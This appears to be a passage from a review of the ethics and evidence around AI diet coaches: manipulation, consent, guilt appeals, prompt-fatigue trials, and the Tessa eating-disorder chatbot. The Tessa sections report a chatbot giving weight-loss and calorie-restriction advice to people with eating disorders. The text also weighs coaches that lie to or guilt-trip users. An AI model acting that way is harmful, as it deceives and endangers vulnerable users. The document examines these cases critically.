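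The plain fact can also do harm, so a company can't show that its messages are safe just by showing that they aren't manipulative. Ines might read about the olive oil and stop using it. The message would pass the tests of voluntariness and hidden influence because it is true, open and easy to ignore. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander would still hold the designers responsible for harm they could have predicted, and Spahn could call the message inappropriate.

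*Two ethical concerns* combines several of these ideas into three conditions for acceptable persuasion: it must not block or significantly burden users' options, users must know that something is influencing them and how, and the influence must serve their interests and their own goals. These conditions allow emotional appeals and peer pressure, whereas an older, common view in bioethics counts only reasons as persuasion and treats everything between reasons and coercion as manipulation. The older view would treat the plea as manipulation whatever Dana knows about it, but the three conditions allow it if the coach has told her that it uses guilt and she shares the goal. The three conditions are the better guide for a diet coach because the older view classes both a cheerful tone of voice and a lie as manipulation.

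### Stronger means for a good end

Some people think a health goal justifies more than this. Poor diet contributes to serious diseases, and many people who eat badly wish they didn't. A white lie or a little guilt seems a small wrong if it gets them to eat better and could add years to their lives. *Persuasive technologies and the right to mental liberty* notes the view that persuasive technology could bring large benefits to individuals and society. Spahn points out that people who judge actions by their results will value the change in behaviour first and consider the method only afterwards.

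The argument assumes that stronger methods of persuasion work better, which is not always true. In a preliminary experiment with a robot that discussed COVID rules, *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R* found that storytelling made the robot more persuasive only when the dialogue also followed ethical principles. A lie can also backfire if someone discovers it. But this objection is empirical, so it would fail against a lie that reliably worked and that nobody discovered.

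The reply from autonomy applies even when the lie works. Autonomy here means making choices based on one's own values and beliefs, and a lie gives a person a false belief to base their choice on. Spahn describes a demanding version, associated with Kant, in which an action is truly moral only if the person is motivated at least partly by understanding why it is right. By that standard, a person who behaves well because a device tricked them has done the right thing for the wrong reason.

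Few people could meet the standard every day, since most brush their teeth out of habit. Spahn also describes a weaker position, in which reason has to justify our principles but needn't motivate every act. It allows devices that help weak-willed people do what they already think is right. The reply from autonomy is therefore much stronger against lies and concealed pressure, which distort Dana's judgement, than against a reminder, which helps her act on a judgement she has already made.

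Paternalism means steering or overriding people's choices for their own good without their agreement. It also assumes that someone knows what is good for them. *How Can Persuasive Technology Help People Choose for Themselves?*, a 2013 conference talk, observed that designers use persuasive technology when they already know what the person should do, and use other kinds of systems to help people choose. But designers often don't know what a person should eat. An 80-year-old, for example, may reasonably prefer butter to a slightly lower risk of heart disease. Nickel and Spahn argue that designers cannot foresee how each user would balance such values in every situation.

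Stronger methods of persuasion make that problem worse because they make users less likely to refuse, and a refusal may be the designer's only sign that the goal is wrong. If guilt gets the 80-year-old to give up butter, the data will show a success even if the goal was wrong.

Neither reply rules out all paternalism. A coach that refuses to give Ines a calorie deficit overrides her stated wish for her own good, but it does so openly, by withholding its help, and she can argue with it or look elsewhere. A coach can be paternalistic about goals without using manipulative methods, and for users like Ines that is probably the right approach.

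### When people ask to be pushed

A better defence of strong means doesn't rely on paternalism. Suppose Dana knows that she skips her log on Wednesdays and regrets it the next day, so she tells the coach, "If I try to skip, make me feel guilty." Spahn mentions the extended will, a philosophical idea developed by Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson. People often arrange their surroundings to help them follow through on a decision, as when someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits doesn't keep any at home. A coach could be part of such an arrangement.

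*Behavior change beyond intervention* points out that research on persuasive technology has concentrated on designers' intentions. This may be why tests of manipulation barely address people who ask to be pushed. Once Dana has asked, the plea is no longer hidden and it serves her own aim, so forbidding it would itself be paternalistic.

Her request might even extend to some falsehoods. Just as people set their clocks ten minutes fast to avoid being late, Dana could ask the coach to overstate her calories by 10%, so that she stops at a displayed 2,000 after eating about 1,820. Read literally, the rule against misinforming forbids this, even though she knows about it and chose it. The main danger is that someone else, such as a doctor who asks to see her food diary, might rely on the numbers.

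Still, a request covers only what the person meant by it. "Push me" does not give permission to lie about other people's success, because Dana would have had no reason to expect a lie. Ines could also make the same request just as sincerely, and her illness may have prompted it. The defence works for requests that reflect someone's considered aims, and a coach can't learn those aims just by recording the request.

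### Consent to tactics learned later

*Two ethical concerns* sketches a consent procedure based on the work of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that consent should protect people from deception and coercion. Users agree separately to the goal, the persuasive methods, the kinds of message they will get and the use of their data. An app for cutting down on alcohol, for example, might ask whether it may use self-monitoring and whether it may send up to five texts a day, with "yes", "no" and "more info" as the options. Users can change their answers at any time.

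Asking for consent in advance works well for a coach with a fixed list of methods. But if Dana agrees to "encouraging messages" in the first week, and a bandit algorithm learns in the fifth that guilt works on her, she hasn't agreed to guilt. If the coach had asked her at the start to accept whatever works, she would have agreed without knowing which methods it would use. If it asks about every new message, she will soon click "OK" without reading, as many people already do with terms and conditions.

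Asking for consent by category would be more workable. The coach could vary its facts and praise freely but would have to ask before using guilt for the first time, and explain why: "Messages about letting people down seem to work on you. May I use them?" The question would also tell Dana what the system had learned about her, which would answer much of the objection that its influence is hidden. This rule would be harder to enforce with an LLM, which can start using guilt halfway through an otherwise factual reply, so the system would need a way to check its messages against her choices.

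*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports proposals to start from the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for research on people, when designing AI that influences behaviour. Those principles require respect for people's autonomy and benefits that outweigh the risks. When a bandit algorithm tests how Dana responds to guilt, it is experimenting on her, even if her coach's makers think of it as a product feature.

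Consent can also become outdated. *Algorithmic seduction*, a paper on consumer marketing, argues that consenting once does not secure a person's autonomy, and that persuasive systems should preserve the psychological capacities people need to choose for themselves. Diet coaches aim to change people, so Dana may not want in week ten what she accepted in week one. Little is known about how well any consent procedure handles this. *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical legal implications*, a review of persuasive systems, found that researchers had neglected both patients' consent and the potential for manipulation, and that none of the studies focused on long-term assessment.

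Withdrawing consent can be harder than deleting an app. *Two ethical concerns* gives the example of someone recovering from severe burnout who uses persuasive technology to return to work. She may no longer want it, but giving it up could complicate her return. An employee whose company paid for a device might have to repay the cost.

Someone who wants the coach but not the guilt also needs an option short of deleting the app. Dana should be able to turn off one tactic and erase what the system has learned about her response to it. Otherwise, an LLM that still has her profile may generate a politer message that exploits the same weakness. The coach shouldn't contest her decision either. Saying "I'll be sad if you turn this off" would use guilt to discourage her from turning guilt off.

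Easy withdrawal conflicts with the best defence of strong means, because a push is weak if Dana can cancel it as soon as she feels it. *Two ethical concerns* considers a similar worry, that withdrawal could interfere with the persistence that change requires, and gives priority to voluntary use. This seems right for diet coaches, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If Dana cancels on a bad Wednesday, she loses one log entry and can start again on Thursday. If the coach overrules a real change of mind, it keeps pressing someone who has said no, and for Ines, saying no might be a sign of recovery.

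### Concern from a machine

Dana knows her coach is a program. If deceiving people means giving them false beliefs, and she doesn't believe the program can be sad, then "I'll be sad if you skip today" doesn't deceive her about its feelings. Novels and films also move people who know the characters don't exist.

However, the message can influence Dana even if she doesn't believe it. Alberts and colleagues summarise research in which people applied social expectations to computers whether or not they thought the computers had humanlike qualities. In one study, people described self-checkout machines and notifications as rude or patronising even though they knew neither the system nor its designers had necessarily meant to offend. Dana's knowledge may protect her from a false belief, but she may still feel guilty. The plea then looks more like emotional pressure than deception, and the question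 is whether she can resist it. Films differ here too, because people choose to be moved by them, and most films don't ask for anything afterwards.

Expressed concern can also give a user the false impression that the company will look after her, or that a real person is watching, as one user of the WhatsApp exercise coach came to feel. People who know, when asked, that something is a machine can still lose sight of this during a conversation. Alberts and colleagues note that harm can build up over a relationship when a system reveals that its earlier expressions were not truthful. For example, a coach might say on Monday that it worries about Dana's tiredness and on Tuesday show no record of it.

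Spahn shifts the question from whether the machine is sincere to whether its makers are, which suggests a way to write such messages honestly. "You told me this mattered to you" makes roughly the same appeal as the plea, and it is true if Dana did say so. "We'd like you to keep going" may also be true, though Dana might want to know whether the makers want this for the sake of her health or to keep her subscription.

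### How people judge a machine that lies or plays on guilt

Guerini and colleagues tested what people think of such methods by adapting the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save others. Their 124 participants were psychology students in northern Italy, about three quarters of them women. In each scenario, a persuader urged a man called Alex to act. The persuader was a human stationmaster in half of the conditions and a computer surveillance system in the other half, and students were assigned to conditions at random.

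Every student judged twelve cases, which combined three scenarios with four kinds of message. In one scenario, Alex could divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In another, he could push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The third was like the second, but the trolley threatened to cause an epidemic that would kill half the world's population.

The plain argument was that the man would die but the five would live. One emotional message repeated the argument and added that Alex would become a hero, and another added that he would feel guilty for the rest of his life if he did nothing. The lie was that the large man could not die from the fall. The students said whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use each message.

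| | Footbridge, five lives | Footbridge, half the world | All three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 43% | 65% | 57% |
| Lie | 40% | 61% | 55% |
| Argument plus "you will become a hero" | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Argument plus guilt | 22% | 29% | 24% |

Guerini and colleagues had expected people to accept arguments more readily than lies, but the students found the two about equally acceptable. The students disliked the emotional messages much more. These messages repeated the plain argument and added one sentence about guilt, which more than halved the argument's acceptability. False claims fail all four tests and emotional appeals fail only some, so the students' ranking is close to the reverse of the philosophers' ranking.

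Although the averages for arguments and lies were equal, students disagreed somewhat about which was more acceptable. A further analysis of individual students' answers found that, apart from a general tendency to accept or reject persuasion, the clearest pattern was that students who were relatively tolerant of lies tended to be less tolerant of arguments, and vice versa. Perhaps some thought it kinder to lie to Alex than to ask him to knowingly kill someone, but the students weren't asked for their reasons.

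The results also bear on whether good ends justify stronger means. Raising the stakes from five lives to half of humanity increased acceptance of the lie by 21 percentage points and of the plain argument by about as much, so the students seem to have become more willing to see the man pushed rather than to excuse lying in particular. Acceptance of the guilt message rose by only seven points, and acceptance of the hero message fell slightly.

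Whether the persuader was a person or a machine made no significant difference. The two groups accepted 40% and 45% of the messages. People may still hold the two to different standards, since the study could have missed a small difference, and the machine was a voice on an intercom, not a coach the students had talked to for months. The dilemmas also differ from dieting. Alex's choice affected other people's lives, whereas a diet coach tries to change what users do for themselves, and students might be less forgiving of a lie told to them about their own eating.

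Guerini and colleagues suggest that systems could increase their impact by targeting people who find persuasion more acceptable. A diet coach that did this would record which users object to being lied to and lie to the rest. But a user who finds it acceptable to lie to Alex in a trolley dilemma has not agreed to let her own coach lie to her.

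## What repeated prompting does over weeks and months

The tests for manipulation apply to one message at a time, but Dana's coach praises her most evenings for nine weeks, and the effect of the same words can change. At first she may respond partly because the coach is new, a novelty effect that wears off. She may also habituate, responding less to a prompt because it is repeated. Qian, Walton and colleagues warn in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that a habituated person may stop noticing the prompt at all.

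Dana may also find the prompts annoying, or feel guilty when she ignores them. Logging may become a habit, so that she does it without thinking when she clears the table. Her own reasons for logging may weaken as she starts doing it for the praise. Or she may come to depend on the prompts and forget to log without them.

Suppose that in week one Dana logs dinner on 70% of evenings when the coach prompts her and 40% of evenings when it doesn't, so a prompt adds 30 percentage points. The table uses invented numbers to show how each process, acting alone, might change those figures by week ten.

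| Process | With a prompt | Without a prompt | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of novelty | 50% | 20% | A new device raises both figures for a while |
| Habituation | 40% | 40% | The prompt works again after a break or in new words |
| Annoyance | 30% | 40% | She mutes the app |
| Guilt | 70% | 40% | She feels bad when she skips a log |
| Habit | 70% | 70% | She carries on after the prompts stop |
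| Weakened self-motivation | 70% | 20% | She no longer cares about logging for its own sake |
| Dependence on the prompt | 70% | 20% | She still wants to log, but forgets |

Habituation and habit both reduce the prompt's effect to zero, but with habituation the coach has stopped working, while with habit Dana no longer needs it. Dependence increases the effect from 30 points to 50, so a company that tracked only this number would think its prompts were improving. Guilt does not show up in the logging record. Weakened self-motivation and dependence produce identical records, so somebody has to ask Dana whether she forgets to log, which a kitchen timer would solve, or has stopped caring, which it would not.

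### Deciding by chance whether to send a prompt

If a coach prompts Dana only when she seems likely to skip, it will prompt her on her worst evenings, and comparing those with her other evenings can make the prompts look useless. A micro-randomised trial avoids this problem because the software chooses at random whether to send a prompt at each moment when one might help. An ordinary randomised controlled trial usually assigns each person once, for example to a coach or to no coach, but a micro-randomised trial can assign the same person hundreds of times. Researchers can then compare that person's prompted and unprompted moments and see whether the difference changes over time.

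The simplest model of that change is a straight line:

effect of a prompt = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × day

The first day is day 0, so *b*₀ is the effect at the start and *b*₁ is how much the effect changes each day. If a prompt initially adds 30 percentage points to Dana's chance of logging and the effect shrinks by half a point a day, it reaches zero on day 60 (30 ÷ 0.5).

An effect measured this way depends on the prompting schedule. Qian and colleagues point out that one more prompt may do almost nothing for people who get four a day and have lost interest, but may work well for people who get one every other day. The design can also miss harm that carries over from one day to the next. If Monday's message makes Dana dread the app on Tuesday too, she will log less on evenings with and without a message, and the difference between them may not change. Detecting that harm would require a separate group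 of people who never get prompts.

### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. In a 42-day micro-randomised trial, it had a 0.6 probability of sending a suggestion at each of five daily times chosen by the user. Half of the suggestions proposed a walk of two to five minutes, and the other half proposed a shorter break from sitting. The app sent nothing if the user seemed to be driving or was already walking. The researchers wanted users to see two suggestions a day, but pilot tests showed that about one a day went unseen in a bag or coat pocket, so they sent three.

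The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion increased it by 14%, or about 35 steps, and the confidence interval narrowly included no effect. This average conceals a large change. Qian and colleagues analysed data from 37 participants on a logarithmic scale, where an effect of 0.507 means that steps are multiplied by *e*^0.507, or 1.66. They estimated *b*₀ at 0.507 and *b*₁ at −0.018, which gives:

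- day 0: 0.507, or 66% more steps
- day 20: 0.507 − 0.360 = 0.147, or 16% more steps
- day 28: 0.507 − 0.504 = 0.003, or almost no difference

By the last day, the line implies 21% fewer steps after a suggestion than without one. Perhaps the suggestions irritated some people enough that they walked less. But a straight line can't level off, so an effect that faded to zero and stayed there could produce the same figure. The evidence that the effect faded is much stronger than the evidence about when it ended. The 95% confidence interval for *b*₁ runs from −0.031 to −0.006, and if *b*₀ stays at 0.507, those values put the zero point anywhere from day 16 to day 85.

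The slope also doesn't show why the effect faded. Qian and colleagues suspected habituation or burden, but the difference would also shrink if people began taking short walks without a suggestion. In a second trial, the HeartSteps team used an algorithm that sends fewer suggestions to people whose response is weakening, to try to stop the decline. Even if people walk more in the half hour after a suggestion, they may not walk more that day, because they may walk less in the evening.

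### Newer trials of prompts

*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports a decline like the one in HeartSteps. In DIAMANTE, a six-week study of students, motivational text messages increased daily steps but had less effect as time went on. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes the design of a year-long successor to HeartSteps. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten of the successor's participants, selected partly because less than 40% of their key data was missing. Their records can show how a person's walking varies over a year, but this selection would exclude people who got fed up and stopped answering.

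Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, analysed 287 people with high blood pressure in a six-month trial, though a quarter of them were in it for 37 days or less. Four times a day, an app had a one-in-four chance of sending a message about either moving more or choosing less salty food. The activity messages changed step counts in the next hour by about 1%, with a confidence interval from 2% fewer to 4% more. The food messages did not increase the lower-salt choices people recorded over the next day.

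However, the food messages nearly doubled use of the app in the following hour. This effect was largest at first and shrank over the six months, though it never disappeared. Golbus and colleagues suggest that people had either absorbed the advice or grown used to the messages, but their data don't show which. People may also have chosen less salty food without recording it.

The whole programme, which combined messages with goals and feedback, did better than the messages did in a one-hour test. Its users took 489 more steps a day and consumed 285 mg less sodium than people who had only a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor, but their blood pressure was no lower. The goals and feedback may have made the difference, or the messages may have worked too slowly for the one-hour test to detect.

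*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reminders help form a habit. Participants in Switzerland each chose a daily event, such as finishing lunch, and planned to follow it with a brisk 15-minute walk. For 105 days, the app randomly determined whether to send a reminder and, separately, whether to ask for a written commitment that morning. Every evening, participants rated how automatic the walk had become. Forty people began this phase and 12 asked to stop. The main analysis covered the 24 who answered often enough.

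Reminders alone did not strengthen the habit or increase recorded walks or daily steps. Only seven of the 24 people finished above the midpoint of the habit scale. Participants rated the habit as slightly stronger on days when they took the walk, so repetition may have helped. When Baretta and colleagues included all 40 people, reminders had a negative effect on habit. This could happen if people began waiting for the phone instead of treating the end of lunch as their cue to walk, but the effect was one result among many and did not appear in the main analysis.

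None of these trials tested prompts to log meals, the kind Dana's coach sends. Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for such a trial, *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, and note that people often stop logging quickly.

### Longer use and greater weight loss

A coach can hold people's attention for longer without helping them lose more weight. In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) enrolled 45 people to keep a diet and exercise record for four weeks, with the option of two more. A third used the Autom robot, a third used a computer with the same software and touch screen but no face or voice, and a third used a paper log. Autom varied its small talk so that two conversations were very unlikely to be identical, which may have slowed habituation.

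| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People used the robot for nearly twice as long as the paper log, and some kept using it after the six weeks ended. Weight loss did not differ significantly between groups. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected everyone who joined to lose some weight and the benefit of longer use to take much longer to appear. They still describe longer use as an indicator of longer-term success, which is plausible, but their study could not test it. Their statistics imply that they compared only about 33 people, or 11 per group, so they could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

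A six-week study is long for a field where many studies last a single session, but six weeks may be too short for people to get used to a talking robot in the kitchen. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter observed 30 households with robot vacuum cleaners for six months because little was known about what happens after the novelty wears off.

*An Internet-Based Virtual Coach to Promote Physical Activity Adherence in Overweight Adults* (Watson, Bickmore and colleagues, 2012) reports a 12-week randomised trial with 70 people, 62 of whom completed it. Everyone got a pedometer and a website that displayed their steps. Half also had a coach, an animated character on their home computer that set goals and commented on their progress. Average daily steps fell from 7,174 to 6,149 in the group without the coach and barely changed in the group with it (6,943 to 7,024). The main comparison,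 between the beginning and the end, narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = .07). An analysis of all four three-week periods was significant (*P* = .02), but it included only people with data for every period.

The coach may therefore have prevented a decline in walking, but it did not produce a significant difference in body mass index. People who met the coach more often did not walk more. Similarly, in the seven-week nutrition trial, the version that people used on more days did not consistently improve their diets. Watson and colleagues had staff contact anyone who had not talked to the coach for a week, so some of the persistence may have been due to staff rather than the software.

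Of the 31 coached participants who answered the final questions, 18 agreed that the coach motivated them to be more active, and 27 said they felt guilty if they skipped an appointment. Watson and colleagues suggest that guilt may have helped some people by making them feel accountable. The coach also seemed to work less well for people dissatisfied with it, though the differences were not statistically significant.

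### Weight loss without a comparison group

In the Autom study, the people who kept paper logs lost 2.4% of their weight. Anyone who tests a diet coach without a comparison group risks crediting it with a similar loss that would have happened anyway.

Stein and Brooks (2017), in *A Fully Automated Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Weight Loss*, reported that figure for Lark, a text-based phone coach. Doctors in Nevada and southern California offered it to overweight patients, and 239 downloaded it. The analysis covered only the 70 who had entered at least two weights and used the coach in at least four separate weeks. They lost an average of 2.4% of their body weight over about 15 weeks. If the other 169 lost nothing, the average for all 239 was 0.7%. One user's recorded loss of 54 kg, which may have been a typing error, accounts for nearly a third of the average loss in kilograms.

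Lark's users also appeared to eat better. The share of logged meals that were healthy rose from 51% at the start to 67% at 21 weeks, but the later figure is based on only 33 meals, compared with 808 at the start. People still logging after five months probably differ from those who stopped, so the percentage could have risen even if nobody changed what they ate.

*Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors* (Lyzwinski, Elgendi and Menon, 2023) lists two reports on Paola, a chatbot that sent educational messages and weekly check-ins. One describes a 12-week pilot with 28 people and the other reports an average weight loss of 1.3 kg among 31 people, both without a comparison group.

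In Monash Lens' *Diet and weight loss*, the researcher Nicole Robinson describes a trial of a robot that helped people cut down on snacks and sugary drinks. It asked them what they would need to do if they wanted to change, then helped them make a plan. People who completed the programme more than halved their snacking episodes and lost an average of 4.4 kg. The result is promising, but the interview leaves out any comparison group results, the length of the programme and the number of people who dropped out, so it can't show how much of the weight loss was due to the robot.

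Controlled trials of similar coaches have been less encouraging. Lyzwinski and colleagues describe one with 136 women in which a 12-week programme had no significant effect on weight, activity or fast food intake, and 44% dropped out. In a Korean trial with 106 people, a lifestyle chatbot strengthened habits after four weeks, but the groups no longer differed in habits after 12, so a one-month trial would have shown only the improvement. The chatbot group did remain more active.

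### Whether prompts crowd out a person's own motives

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people persist longer at an activity when they feel that they chose it, are good at it and have the support of others. It predicts that pressure and rewards can crowd out a person's own motives. In the theory's best-known experiments, people paid to solve puzzles tended to play with them less once the pay stopped than people who had never been paid.

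Under the theory, messages that look similar can affect Dana differently. "You've cooked at home four times this week" tells her that she is managing well. "You must log tonight or you'll lose your gold badge" gives her a reason to log that disappears with the badge. After months of the second message, she may forget that she once wanted to understand why she was tired.

Research on coaches gives this some support. Older adults in one study that Lyzwinski and colleagues reviewed wanted a coach with a supportive tone, not an authoritarian or patronising one. Watson's participants reported guilt, which suggests that some of them felt pressured to keep appointments regardless of what they wanted for themselves. But neither study tested whether people lost their own motivation, and people can dislike a bossy message without coming to care less about their health.

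The puzzle experiments also may not apply to dieting, because puzzles are fun and crowding out requires existing enjoyment or interest. Few people find calorie logging absorbing, and many start a diet because a doctor told them to. Prompts might help them achieve the early successes that make cooking or walking feel worthwhile. Golbus and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 500 people, in which participants preferred choosing between supportive and controlling wording to being given the supportive wording that researchers assumed they would like. This fits the theory's emphasis on choice, but it counts against a rule that coaches should never sound commanding.

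A direct test would give one group controlling prompts and another supportive prompts for several months, then stop the prompts and compare both groups with people who had never received any. The trials described here did not do this. Many also offered rewards. HabitWalk, for example, paid participants up to 100 Swiss francs, depending on how many evening questionnaires they completed. Some people may have kept using the app for the money, so dropout could be higher among unpaid users.

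### After the prompts stop

If coaching weakens people's own motives or makes them dependent, they should do worse after it ends than people who never had a coach. Fichtner, Armbruster and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Interactive Web-Based Health Program for Weight Loss*, provide the best evidence on this. They randomly assigned about 3,000 adults in Germany to a 12-week automated coach, with personal plans, feedback and push messages, or to a website that only gave information. They followed both groups for a year after the programme.

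| Average weight lost since the start | End of programme | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive coach | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Information only | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The coached group had lost significantly more weight than the comparison group by the end of the programme, but had no significant advantage in the long term. It did not end up worse off, contrary to what crowding out would predict. People who used the coach more intensively did not lose more weight.

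That is reassuring, but at each follow-up, data were missing for about 65% of the coached group and 55% of the comparison group. Fichtner and colleagues used statistical methods to fill the gaps, but these can't show what happened to people who left for reasons the data didn't capture. If the coach discouraged some users, they might well have been the ones who didn't reply. Weight is also an indirect measure of dependence, because someone can keep weight off while feeling lost without daily instructions.

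A commercial service can also end without warning, whereas participants in a trial usually know from the start when it will finish. The company may close, raise its price or replace the language model behind the coach with one that writes differently. Dana might then lose her prompts and her food records on the same day. Users who relied on the coach to plan meals would have to learn to do it alone, and those who had grown attached to it might miss it.

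Many of Autom's users did not want to give the robot up. This could indicate attachment or dependence, but people are also reluctant to return a useful appliance. Kidd and Breazeal held their final interviews when the study ended, too early to show how people managed without the robot. Szondy and Fazekas count anxiety when a robot is unavailable among the features of attachment, so it is reasonable to predict distress at losing a coach, but the studies described here did not measure it.

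The unwelcome effects researchers have measured are more modest. Prompts lost much of their effect within weeks in some trials, many people stopped using the systems, and most of the coached participants in Watson and colleagues' trial reported guilt. The fading effects and dropout mean that a coach may stop helping, but they don't show that it harmed anyone. The guilt is a real drawback, but Watson and colleagues asked about it only once, so their study can't show whether it grew with repeated prompting or lasted after the coaching ended. The claims that long use makes people dependent, weakens their own motivation or leaves them distressed when a service closes still rest mainly on theory.

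Most of the trials were poorly suited to detecting such harms because they lasted a few months at most, lost many participants and stopped measuring when the coaching stopped. A company with thousands of users could learn more by pausing prompts for a random selection of those who agree, then asking them a month later how they were eating and whether they still wanted to log. It could then begin to distinguish people who had formed a habit from people who had come to need the coach.

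## What happens when dieting advice reaches people with eating disorders

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness, such as anorexia, bulimia or binge eating disorder, marked by disturbed eating and often by distress about food or weight. About 9% of Americans have one at some point in their lives, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*, and only about one in five people with an eating disorder get formal treatment. Any automated diet coach with a large audience will therefore reach people who are ill, most of whom will have no clinician to advise them against using it. Most of the evidence about these people comes from a chatbot's public failure, interviews with specialists and tests of AI models' replies. The trials of calorie-tracking apps were not designed to study them.

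### Ordinary advice and undisclosed illness

Much of the advice that harms people with eating disorders would be fine for someone else. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of generative AI. One of them, the Stanford clinician Brittany Matheson, explained that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Others said that people with eating disorders often think in all-or-nothing terms, and that someone with anorexia may treat general information about "normal" eating or exercise as a set of rules. Most people can go over a calorie guideline and forget about it, but someone with an eating disorder may feel that they have failed and eat even less the next day.

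Ines may also not realise that she is asking for anything unhealthy. The symptoms of eating disorders can be ego-syntonic, meaning that a person experiences them as part of who she is, not as signs of illness. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, warn that such people may ask an AI assistant for help losing weight without recognising the harm. Others know they are ill but hide it, out of shame or because they don't want anyone to interfere.

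Even people who want help with recovery can have goals that come from the illness. In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) recruited 26 women with eating disorders to try a recovery chatbot and asked them to write down their goals. One wanted to lose weight, and another wanted to live healthily by eating small portions. The researchers read every plan and asked both women to revise these goals. A commercial diet app would probably have accepted the goals and started sending reminders.

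Signs of an eating disorder may appear only in how someone asks a question. A user might mention guilt after a meal, fear of gaining weight or anxiety about eating with others, or use slang from pro-anorexia communities, which treat anorexia as something to pursue. Researchers call this implicit vulnerability. A clinician can also consider tone of voice, body language and medical history, but a chatbot usually has only the text.

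### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* how they adapted it from Student Bodies, an online programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Student Bodies worked better with human moderators, but they cost too much to use with large numbers of people. Tessa instead led users through an introduction and eight scripted conversations on topics such as the thin ideal, exercise and bingeing. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. If survey volunteers appeared to have one already, the team excluded them and told them where to find treatment.

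Even the scripted version of Tessa made mistakes. When it asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one described being underweight. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise a moment when she felt confident. KFF Health News reports that Tessa also congratulated a user whose healthy eating goal was not to eat. These replies would have been harmless in response to other answers, but the writers had not anticipated the ones these users gave.

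Chan and colleagues reviewed up to 52,129 user comments to the chatbot Tessa over six months. They replaced most of the praise in its replies with neutral wording and used software to classify comments as positive or negative. In the 26,305 lines of comments received after many of these changes, they found only a few minor errors. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this software meant Tessa was never truly rule-based. But classifying a comment's tone is much less risky than composing a reply, and people still wrote Tessa's replies.

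The scripted program also had a fairly encouraging trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The chatbot group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted the thin ideal. Because the comparison group received nothing, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the program's content.

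The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded Tessa, put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. Such a website attracts people who already have an eating disorder, so Tessa probably began to reach the group that the survey had screened out. Later that year, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks.

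On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline, with a "transition to Tessa", its chatbot. It later said it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It suggested "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, advised her on losing weight and restricting calories. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports Maxwell's claim that NEDA officials first called her account a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots. A psychologist also reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*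 (2023).

The organisations involved disagree about how this happened:

| | NEDA | Cass | Tessa's designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative feature** | Cass never told the charity, which would have refused it | NEDA's contract covered the upgrade | They built and tested only prewritten replies |
| **Snack advice in 2022** | It passed on the complaint | The advice was prewritten, not generated | They did not write it |
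| **Weight-loss advice in 2023** | It first blamed "bad actors", then Cass's changes | It first wondered how a "closed system" had done this, then described the upgrade | Their own version could not have gone "off the rails" |

NEDA could have missed a change that its contract allowed. But TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA's chief executive also said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". That contradicts Cass, and the published accounts do not settle which of them is right.

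The "bad actors" explanation is weak because Maxwell had asked an ordinary opening question. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, NEDA's chief executive describes a 600% surge in traffic from people trying to trick Tessa, and says that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were off-message. But that figure is a share of all messages, and the risk may have been much higher for users who asked their own questions than for those who followed the scripted course.

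All sides agree that Tessa could generate its own replies by 2023 but not during the trial. The trial therefore tested a different product from the one in use in 2023. Returning to the script would have removed the generated advice, but the complaint about snacks suggests that someone would still have needed to check the script.

### Seven kinds of risk

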